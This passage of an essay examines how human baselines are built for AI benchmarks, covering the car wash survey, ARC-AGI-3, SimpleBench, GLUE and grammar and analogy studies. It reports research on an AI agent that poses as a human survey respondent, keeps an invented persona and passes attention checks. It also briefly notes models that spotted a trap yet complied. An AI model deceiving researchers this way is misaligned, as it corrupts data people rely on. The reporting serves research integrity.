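*1.96 × √(0.715 × 0.285 / 10,000) ≈ 0.009*

or 71.5% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. Wunderlich also writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models. By the article's own scores it should be 46, since seven models got at least 8 out of 10, but even this count treats tiny samples as exact. The interval for a perfect ten starts at 72%, so the five perfect scorers come out just above the people. The 43 models with four correct runs or fewer come out below them. The other five, including GPT-5, could be on either side. To measure GPT-5's rate to within 5 points, Opper would have needed about 300 runs.

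The narrow range for people accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes a random sample of the population of interest, which Rapidata didn't draw. Rapidata reaches people through mobile apps, including games, where users can opt to answer short questions instead of watching an advertisement. Wunderlich gives no breakdown of the 10,000 respondents by country, age or first language. If people who use these apps differ from everyone else, asking ten times as many of them would shrink the margin of error without reducing the bias.

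Even with perfect samples, the two figures would measure different things. GPT-5's score estimates how often one system answers correctly when asked the same question repeatedly. The survey asked each person once, so 71.5% is the share of respondents who pressed "drive". Every person could have a 71.5% chance of pressing "drive", or 71.5% of people could always press it and the rest never, and one answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

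Asking everyone twice could, if people forgot their first answer. In the biased-coin case, a person's two answers would match only 59% of the time:

*0.715² + 0.285² ≈ 0.59*

If everyone had a settled answer, each person would give the same answer every time. In Opper's test, 38 of the 53 models gave the same answer in all ten runs. If people are similarly consistent, few of them resemble the "average human" who gets the question right seven times in ten. A fairer comparison would be between people as a group, who scored 71.5%, and models as a group, which scored 20%.

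### What the other 28.5% were doing

About 2,850 people pressed "walk". Some of them may have read the question differently, since it doesn't say where the car is. People rarely ask whether to drive when the answer is obvious, so a charitable listener may assume that something is unusual, for example that the car is already at the car wash, in which case walking makes sense. A Hacker News thread with comments by PaulHoule and layer8 (2026) includes the suggestion that an intelligent listener would ask where the car is, but Rapidata's respondents could only press one of two buttons.

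Others may have reasoned badly, thinking of a short stroll when they saw "50 meters" and stopping there, even though they know that a car wash needs a car. Wu and colleagues found that models can also know a fact and fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed a trap but gone along with the request anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Nobody has asked the people who pressed "walk" the equivalent follow-up question.

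The remaining possibility is careless responding, which means answering without reading or thinking. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think". Either button got them past an advertisement. Slips of the thumb and trouble with English would look the same as carelessness in the data.

The verdict on the models depends on why some people answered "walk". If they read the question differently, "walk" may not be an error. If they reasoned badly, people make the same error as the models. If they weren't reading, attentive people do better than 71.5%, and the models' error could still be non-human.

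### How much carelessness could explain

Suppose that a share *c* of respondents guessed between the two buttons and were right half the time, while the rest read the question and were right at a rate *a*. The survey result is then a mixture:

*0.715 = c/2 + (1 − c)a*

Solving for *a* gives the accuracy of those who were paying attention:

*a = (0.715 − c/2) / (1 − c)*

If 10% of the respondents guessed, attentive people were right 74% of the time. If 20% guessed, attentive people were right 77% of the time. Guessing explains all the "walk" answers only if 57% of the sample ignored the question and guessed. Even for attentive people to have an error rate of 5%, which one might call rare, about 52% of the sample would have to have guessed.

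Careless people don't necessarily guess evenly, though. They may press whichever button is nearest the thumb, and Wunderlich doesn't say whether Rapidata varied the order. The possibilities differ a great deal:

| Careless share | *a* if they guess evenly | *a* if all press "drive" | *a* if all press "walk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 74% | 68% | 79% |
| 20% | 77% | 64% | 89% |
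| 28.5% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 57% | 100% | 34% | impossible |

Under the assumptions most favourable to people, carelessness explains every wrong answer if 28.5% of respondents answered carelessly, but under the least favourable assumptions, careless answers make people look better at the question than they are.

Another objection in the Hacker News thread is that no initial screening removed garbage answers, such as those of users who always pick the first option. Rapidata says it screens users by testing them on questions with known answers, repeating subjective questions later to check for consistency, and excluding those who do badly. This makes a careless share of 57% hard to believe, but a user who passed earlier checks can still answer one question about a car wash carelessly. A careless share of 10 or 20% seems plausible. If those users guessed evenly, roughly a quarter of attentive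 people would still have chosen "walk", which would make it an error that humans also make. The survey alone can't rule out that careless users favored one option.

### What a better survey would add

The simplest remedy is an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it will get right. If it has the same two-button format and careless people pick each button equally often, it also gives an estimate of *c*. If 90% pass, for example, the 10% who fail are half of the guessers, because the other half passed by luck. *c* is then 20%, and the corrected accuracy on the car wash question is 77%.

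A control question can also deal with people who always press the same button. Li and colleagues pair each of their questions with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. For the car wash, they suggest someone who is going there to buy a gift card and should walk. They then calculate

*selectivity = share choosing "drive" when the car is needed − share choosing "drive" when it is not*

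People who guess or always press the same button add nothing to this difference on average. If 71.5% of people chose "drive" for the wash and 60% chose it for the gift card, most of the apparent success would come from a preference for "drive" regardless of the errand. If only 5% chose it for the gift card, most people would have been paying attention to the errand.

Li and colleagues collected human ratings for 100 such pairs from 22 annotators, whom they trained and paid $35 an hour. The annotators chose the demanding option, such as driving, in 96.5% of cases where it was needed and 9.8% of cases where it wasn't, a selectivity of 0.87. Nine of the ten models scored lower. But the researchers had used the same ratings to decide which items to keep, and had removed items that divided the annotators. They acknowledge that this makes the human figure optimistic.

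One of the discarded items has the same number as the car wash scenario. It failed validation after a rewrite, and the records don't include the reason. The annotators may have disagreed about the answer, found the wording unnatural, or objected to the gift card version. The failure suggests that the car wash question is harder to turn into a clean test item than its fame implies, but it doesn't show how the annotators would have judged the original question.

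Paying for correct answers gives people a reason to think. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares AI agents with 240 people who repeatedly chose between roads. The participants received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 for shorter average travel times. The researchers also asked them about their understanding of the rules. On the car wash question, a bonus would probably raise the share choosing "drive", but it would also alert people that they could get the answer wrong. The result would therefore show how people can answer when they try, rather than how they answer a stranger's casual question.

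Asking the same people again after a delay would show whether their answers are settled. People who were guessing would change their answers about half the time. Answering "walk" both times is harder to interpret, because it could reflect a considered reading of the question or a persistent mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan have found that people sometimes repeat and defend wrong answers.

Opper required the models to give reasons, but Rapidata did not require people to. With reasons, a researcher could distinguish someone who wrote "I assumed the car was already there" from someone who wrote "it's only 50 metres". Some reasons are still ambiguous. In Opper's *10x run results*, one answer recommends walking to the car wash and driving the clean car home. This makes sense if the car is already there, but the model may equally have lost track of it. Explaining a choice also slows people down and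 may change their answer, so a survey should ask for the reason after the choice.

One could test the ambiguity directly by adding "my car is parked at home" for half of the respondents and seeing whether more of them choose "drive". The extra length might itself change the answers, so in their tests of models, Li and colleagues also use a version with an irrelevant clause of the same length. Stating the missing fact raised the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did. If the sentence about the car led more people to choose "drive", it could have done so by ruling out the charitable reading or by reminding hasty readers that the car matters. Respondents' stated reasons would help to show which it was.

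### Chatbots answering in place of people

All these remedies assume that the respondents are people. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired crowd workers to summarise research abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46% had used a language model. This was a writing task, where a chatbot saves effort, and people still took part by copying and pasting text.

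*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) describes an AI agent that completes surveys without a human worker. It keeps up an invented persona, remembers its earlier answers and writes in a style that suits the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. These checks are meant to catch people who aren't reading the questions, so they rarely catch a language model, which reads all of the text.

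Requiring written reasons offers some protection against people who paste in a chatbot's answer. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in their own words. The researchers audited these texts and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones or whom they suspected of using AI. Over the whole project they removed more than 350 people for failing various quality checks. But such suspicions can be wrong, and an agent like Westwood's is designed to write text that doesn't raise them. Keystroke records are also less useful against software that can imitate typing. It is safer to control who takes part, for instance by recruiting people whose identity the researchers can verify or by testing them in a room without their phones. Either would make a sample of 10,000 very expensive.

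Chatbots probably distorted the Rapidata survey very little, although some readers suspected that respondents had asked ChatGPT because people and GPT-5 had such similar scores. Pressing a button is quicker than consulting a chatbot, and a correct answer earned nothing extra. Copying from chatbots would also mostly have lowered the share of respondents choosing "drive", since ChatGPT answered "walk" in the original Mastodon post, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so in all ten of Opper's runs. If 10% of respondents had copied, and their chatbots had answered "drive" as rarely as Opper's 53 models, 77% of the other respondents would have chosen "drive".

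If the survey were repeated, the bias could go the other way. If 10% of respondents now used a chatbot that always said "drive", a true rate of 71.5% would appear as 74%. Many people have also now heard the question and its answer, so a new survey would work better with a fresh question of the same kind, such as the one about the tyres.

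## Average person, expert or best performer: choosing the comparison group

In the car wash survey, 71.5% of people chose "drive", but the human score depends on how their answers are combined. In a random group of five respondents, a majority would choose "drive" 86% of the time, and at least one person would choose it 99.8% of the time. If the whole sample decided by majority vote, people would score 100%.

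Whether "comparable people" seldom give a model's answer therefore depends on which people researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

### What each comparison can support

| Comparison | What it measures | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | Mean score of a representative sample | The model is more or less accurate than that population overall |
| Median person | The score that half of the sample exceeds | The model does better than half of people |
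| Trained annotator | Mean score of people who have learned the task | People can do this once they know what the task requires |
| Domain expert | Mean score of people qualified in the subject | The model matches specialists on such questions |
| Best performer | Highest score in the sample | No tested person did better than the model |
| Majority vote | Whether the most common answer to each item is correct | The model does as well as a group that pools its answers |
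| At least one solver | Whether anyone solved the item | The item is possible for a person |

Calling a model "superhuman" is justified only if it does better than the best human. That standard depends on how many people researchers test, because the best of 900 people will usually beat the best of nine.

A group's majority vote can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions independently. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

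Majority votes are particularly unsuitable for judging whether an error is non-human, because they hide the errors people make. If 40% of people give the model's wrong answer on every question and the rest answer correctly, the majority vote of a large sample still gets full marks. Counting a question as solved if at least one person solves it hides even more errors, because nine people out of ten can make the model's mistake without changing the score.

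The right group also depends on the background knowledge a question requires. Most people would have to guess at a virology question, so making the same error as a model reveals little about how either reasons. Virologists are a better comparison. For the car wash question, any adult who knows what a car wash does is qualified. If one in five of these adults makes an error, it is a human error, even if the best performers never make it.

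### Solvable by people, but not by most of them

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games, called environments, from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a grid of coloured cells and get no instructions. They have to work out what their actions do, what counts as winning, and how to get through increasingly difficult levels.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 participants. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment solved. They each tried about nine environments, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each.

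ARC Prize summarises the result as "100% solvable by humans", which follows from how the foundation chose the environments. About ten people tried each candidate, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Developers revised or dropped the rest. An environment can therefore qualify even if most people cannot solve it. If one person in five can solve it, it has a 62% chance of passing with ten testers. If only one in ten can, the chance is 26%.

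ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public environments. People made 342 attempts at them and solved the environment in 145, or 42%. The same attempts give very different pictures of human ability:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Environments that at least two people solved | 25 of 25 |
| Environments that more than half of the players solved | 6 of 25 |
| Environments that every player solved | 1 of 25 |
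| Share of attempts that succeeded | 42% |

The 42% is also an imperfect measure of ability. An attempt counts as a failure even if the player misses only the last level. In the environment bp35, two of 14 players finished, but at least eight of the other 12 completed six or more of the nine levels. Many people also gave up early. Across all the environments tested, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and the $5 bonus gave participants a reason to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. On the other hand, the foundation excluded sessions that people rushed through with little effort, which probably raised the success rate, and it designed the public environments to be easier than the 110 private ones.

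Nobody tried more than a fraction of the 135 environments, so the data do not show that any one person could solve them all. The foundation's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, has a similar human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that an average of nine or ten people tried each task and at least two of them solved at least part of it. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

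"100% solvable" is therefore good evidence that the games require no special training. But at least half of the players failed in most of the public environments, so a model that fails a game has not necessarily done something people rarely do.

### From the second-best player to the median

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on whether it wins. For each level it completes,

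*level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²*

so a model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight.

ARC Prize first used the action count of the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but found that this gave luck too much influence. On at least one level, players could not tell at the start which path was shortest, and those who chose wrong could no longer match the lowest action count. A couple of lucky players could therefore set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not meet. ARC Prize switched to the median player's action count. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a weak score on one level no longer ruled out a perfect total. Together, these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

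The median covers only the people who completed the level. In the environment sp80, two of 12 players completed all six levels, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. The median of all 12 players completed two levels. Each level's weight is its number, which limits that player's score for the environment to

*(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ≈ 14%*

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 thus represents a typical successful player, who is considerably better than a typical player.

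Models have gone from far below this standard to above it within a year. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among four leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. In a run with that system, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

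This is strong evidence that Astra outperforms the average member of the public on these games, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. To show that it outperforms everyone, ARC Prize would have to compare it with the best player on each level.

Action counts show how efficiently a player won but reveal little about mistakes. ARC Prize has also released step-by-step replays of all 342 human attempts, so researchers can check whether a model gets stuck where people do.

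### Baselines of nine and twenty people

SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions, bases its human baseline on far fewer people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. In the original comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, scored 41.7%.

People no longer hold that lead. The claim on the project's website that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out. A copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

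Whether these models have overtaken the average person depends on how precise the human figure is. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, reports that the participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 randomly selected questions. That makes 225 answers. If all nine people were equally able, the margin of error would be

*1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048*

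or nearly 5 percentage points either way. People usually differ in ability, which makes the average of nine less certain. If *s* is the standard deviation of the nine scores, then

*margin = 2.31 × s / √9*

where 2.31 replaces the usual 1.96 because the sample is so small. A standard deviation of 10 points would give a margin of 7.7 points, and one of 15 points would give a margin of about 11.5.

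Even the narrowest of these margins gives a range of 79% to 89%, which includes all three models. The models have caught up with the nine participants, but the sample is too small to show whether they have passed the average of the population it represents. The sample was large enough to support the original claim, because no plausible sampling error could explain a 42-point lead over o1-preview.

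The 225 answers also average about one per question, which is too few to show how often people choose any particular wrong option. This is a serious gap for a test that includes trick questions.

People still score far higher than models on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from Scale AI and Elorian. Its 522 questions ask what an image or video implies without showing it directly. One asks whether a diver can see a particular fish, which depends on which way the diver is facing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) reports that 20 annotators scored 93.1%, compared with 53.6% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard.

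Guo and colleagues give a margin of error for every model but not for the people. The annotators were unsure about 63 tasks and sure about 459, a total of 522, so there seems to have been one human answer per task. Treating these answers as independent gives an estimated margin of about 2 points for the people. Differences between annotators would widen it, but not by enough to explain a gap of 38 points.

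The selection of tasks matters more. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 tasks and kept 522, or 15%. They kept a task only if reviewers approved it in three successive rounds, and one ground for rejection was a lack of unanimous agreement on the answer. They also dropped many tasks for other reasons, such as the answer being plainly visible in the image. The 93.1% is therefore closer to a measure of how often one more annotator agrees with an answer that several people have already accepted, and is not an estimate of how well people interpret everyday scenes in general.

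This kind of selection helps identify non-human errors, because a wrong answer is stronger evidence of one when people nearly always agree on the right answer. About 36 of the 522 human answers were wrong, while GPT-6 Astra fails about 242 tasks in an average run. Even if all 36 human failures were on those 242 tasks and repeated the model's answers exactly, the annotators would have shared the model's error only 15% of the time. The true figure is probably lower. A similar upper limit can't be calculated from SimpleBench or ARC-AGI-3.

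The limit still depends on the answer key. One question asks what caused the items and debris in a picture to end up in a pile. GPT-6 Astra answered that it was an earthquake, but the accepted answer is that the cause cannot be determined. The question implies that the viewer can identify the cause, so a cooperative person might also have guessed.

It also applies only to people like the annotators, who came from a professional data company. Guo and colleagues warn that an inference is not universal just because people in a demographically narrow group agree on it. They treat their results on questions about people's thoughts and feelings as measuring agreement with the annotators, not the truth about the people shown.

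### Early claims of superhuman performance

In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests that researchers used widely in the late 2010s. They gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples for each test, then combined the workers' answers by majority vote. The human score averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model of May 2019. Nangia and Bowman called the human score a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had little training.

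Models passed 87.1 later that year. That score came from a vote among briefly trained non-experts, so beating it is informative but far from showing that models outperform every person. Voting tends to raise the human score by removing individual slips, while inexperience lowers it, and the single figure does not show which effect was larger.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined later claims that models had outperformed people, concentrating on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, and the reading test SQuAD. In many cases, people had answered only a small part of the test used to score models. The answer keys contained errors, and papers often gave little information about who the human participants were or what they were paid. A model could therefore rank above the human baseline on a leaderboard without anyone knowing who the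 participants were or whether they had tried to do well.

### What a report of a baseline should state

As a remedy, *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* (Cowley and colleagues, 2022) recommends designing the human test to account for differences between human and machine cognition, giving people and algorithms matching trials, and following good practice from psychology. That practice includes ethical review and collecting extra data, such as participants' own accounts of the task.

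McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what AI developers should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. When a developer uses a human baseline, STREAM requires the report to

- describe the people and how the researchers recruited them,
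- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the model's, and
- describe how the researchers elicited that performance, which would include instructions and incentives.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues expect much of the standard to apply to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. They also stress that the standard covers the quality of reporting, so a developer could fully meet it while describing a poor baseline.

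Supporting a claim about non-human errors takes more information than STREAM requires, starting with how many people gave each wrong answer to each item. Readers also need to know whether the researchers used human answers to select the items, as in ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Sixth Sense, and which participants they excluded. If the median leaves out the people who failed, as in ARC-AGI-3, the researchers should state that too.

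In spring 2025, developers still fell some way short of even the existing standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, but only eight were met in full by any of them. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective, and they invited the companies to dispute those judgements before publication.

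Experts are the natural comparison group for these tests, because the concern is that a model could supply specialist skills to someone who lacks them. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was near the level of a specialist. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

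One of those comparisons is unfair to the experts because, on the virology test, they had to identify every correct option in each question, whereas Gemini had to choose only one. The question format also changes how models compare with each other. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose one option, but o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% when they had to find every correct option.

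## Giving people and models the same test

The virology experts took a harder test than Gemini did, but in several well-known disputes about what models can do, the models' defenders have argued that the models had the harder test.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use that knowledge when memory runs short or attention lapses. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" obeys the rules of English, but few readers understand it on first reading because, on Chomsky's account, they run out of memory even though they know the rules.

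In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Ying and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that a score may not reflect the underlying ability if researchers give the task to people and machines in different ways. Millière and Rathkopf treat competence as a computational capacity to succeed at the task, which avoids presupposing that a model knows anything.

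Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student may do well on a test only by cheating, or may know the material but panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers look for tricks behind a model's successes but seldom for obstacles behind its failures.

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as an auxiliary demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from that ability. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The researcher can ask which is the better English sentence and tell the model to reply with 1 or 2. Besides tracking noun-verb agreement, the model must then interpret the question and turn its preference into a number. The researcher can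 instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that this second method often gives better results.

A second obstacle is a limit on computation. A student who can't solve a problem mentally may solve it with pen and paper, just as a model that fails when it has to answer immediately may succeed if it can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". Given the same question, the same model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

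The third obstacle is interference between processes inside the model. Researchers have trained small networks to add numbers on a circular scale, as on a clock face. One network had formed a general method of adding, but answers memorised earlier in training still disrupted its results on new sums. Its accuracy rose once further training removed those memorised answers. Interference is harder to detect than the other two obstacles, because changing the test may not remove it and researchers have to examine the network itself.

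### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the pair "man" and "holds" sits inside the pair "keys" and "are". To choose the right verbs, a reader must track a plural noun and a singular one at the same time. Many linguists consider this kind of nesting a hallmark of human language, so a model's failure at it would be significant.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz et al., 2020) tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. They read sentences one word at a time, at half-second intervals, and had to detect violations such as a singular noun with a plural verb. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions and learned after each sentence whether they were right. Each session began with 40 practice sentences. The students made more mistakes on inner verbs than on outer ones, but they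 stayed above chance. An older type of language model did worse than chance on inner verbs in the longer nested sentences.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, ran a similar test in English on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave each one the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form or the wrong one. Without the words "near the cabinet", GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. With a three-word phrase like this added, all four versions chose the wrong form more than half the time in one arrangement of nouns, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets...".

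The "Humans" in the title are the Italian students, since Lakretz and colleagues tested no English speakers. The students therefore worked in a different language from the models and did a different task. They also received instructions, practice and hundreds of corrections, which the models did not.

Millière recounts that Andrew Lampinen gave another model, Chinchilla, an orientation more like the students' by putting several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions, and it handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people. The examples seem to have mattered more than model size, because GPT-3, which is far larger than GPT-2, failed the same condition without them. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that they were near chance the first few times the students met a difficult structure, even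 after the practice sentences.

The results thus change when people and models are tested under the same conditions. When both receive orientation, the model does at least as well as people. When both receive little or none, people score near chance and the models score below chance in one arrangement of nouns. That gap is much smaller than the one between trained students and an unprepared model.

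The conditions also favoured the models in one respect. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, whereas GPT-2 and Chinchilla can draw on every earlier word in the sentence. Lampinen's result is good evidence that the models' failure was not a fixed limit on their ability, but weaker evidence that they handle nesting better than people, because people might also have done better with the sentence in front of them.

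### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models and people the same question: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. Three OpenAI models from 2022 and early 2023 judged each sentence ten times, for 2,400 answers in total. Each of the 80 human participants judged the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times per sentence. The researchers excluded another 14 people for failing attention checks.

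The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" in 74.7% of cases. None did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. The model text-davinci-003 shows how a tendency to say "yes" can hide behind an overall score. It was right 55.6% of the time and said "yes" 89.1% of the time. If *g* and *u* are the shares of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that it accepted, then

*(g + u) / 2 = 0.891 and (g + 1 − u) / 2 = 0.556*

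so *g* is about 95% and *u* about 84%. It accepted nearly everything. The models also wavered, and gave their less common answer to a sentence 1.84 times out of ten on average. People were more accurate and more consistent on ungrammatical sentences, and they improved as the sentences came round again.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack human-like knowledge of grammar. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) disputed this on three grounds in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*.

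The first was the answer key. Some items it marked ungrammatical used "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers accept. It also marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" wrong, but 43% of participants called it correct. On sentences with one clause nested inside another, people agreed with the key only 47.1% of the time. One of these items is about a trophy "that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was stolen later". It lacks a verb such as "won" after "spokesman", an omission that is easy to miss.

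The second was the answer format. People had to press one of two keys, whereas the models could answer freely and the researchers classified what they wrote. Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact prompt people had seen, including the instruction to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people when scored against the original answer key, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance. The format therefore explains text-davinci-003's bias but not its low accuracy.

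The third was the demand to report a judgement at all. Hu and colleagues wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which of the two the model found more probable. The models chose the grammatical one almost every time, except with the nested sentences that people also found hard. The size of the model's preference even predicted people's answers to individual sentences, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. (The correlations are negative because people were less likely to accept a sentence the more improbable it was for the model.)

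Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that this was a different test, because people had judged single sentences and the models were now choosing between two. They looked for a single cut-off in improbability that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best one classified only 58 to 60% of sentences correctly, which is about as bad as the models' original answers.

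The cut-off is not a fair test of grammatical knowledge, though, because the improbability of a sentence mostly depends on its length and vocabulary. Researchers measure it as surprisal, which adds up over the words:

*surprisal = −Σ log₂ p(word | earlier words)*

Suppose an ordinary word adds 6 bits of surprisal to a sentence and a glaring grammatical mistake adds another 10. A correct 25-word sentence then has a surprisal of 150 bits and a five-word sentence with a mistake has 40, so any cut-off that rejects the short sentence also rejects the long one. Linguists compare pairs of nearly identical sentences because this cancels out the effects of length and vocabulary.

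Leivada and colleagues are right that a preference between two sentences is not a yes-or-no judgement. Against their opponents, they quote an earlier paper by two of them, Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). Hu and Levy tested six models and found that answers to questions about language often differ from the models' underlying probabilities. The match was worse the further a question departed from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Their finding also means that a model with good probabilities may still not answer the question as people do.

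In the retest with the human prompt, Leivada and colleagues also found that Hu and colleagues had scored one model as correct for replying "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". No person would respond like that. One such reply doesn't overturn the result, but it shows that the people scoring the answers also make choices.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. The probabilities are good evidence that the models had learned the grammatical distinctions, but the two older models' answers strongly suggest that they could not reliably use this knowledge to judge a sentence. Errors in this task are weak evidence about a model's grammar, but people made them much less often than the older models did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had largely stopped making them.

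Other studies suggest that the format matters. According to Millière, GPT-3's ratings of sentences on a five-point scale correlated very highly with those of adults. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) covered 148 phenomena in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, using three formats: a rating relative to a reference sentence, a seven-point scale and a choice between two sentences. They attribute their results partly to the tasks themselves and partly to differences in how people and models process language.

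### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT-3 several kinds of analogy puzzle. One kind used strings of letters. For example, if ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter moves two places forward, so the answer is MNQ. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings.

Sceptics suspected that the model was relying on the familiar alphabet, which appears many times in its training data. *Response* (2023) replaced it with an invented one that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j. In this alphabet, x y l changes to x y w by the same rule, so f z t should change to f z j. People and GPT-3 were both given the new order in the prompt. Unusually, *Response* used the human results to check that the altered puzzles were valid, not as the standard for GPT-3.

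In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used analogy puzzles based on alphabets with anywhere from none to 20 letters displaced, and some that used symbols in place of letters. For the simplest class of puzzles, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from GPT models. To check whether the models understood the new alphabets, they named a letter and asked which one came next. If a model passes this check but fails the analogies, misunderstanding the alphabet can't be the only reason. The models did worse on the altered alphabets, which Lewis and Mitchell interpreted as evidence that the models lack general competence at analogy.

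In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the models' errors to poor counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to locate a letter in a list and count forward from it, which language models of that time did badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people, but without code it did significantly worse.

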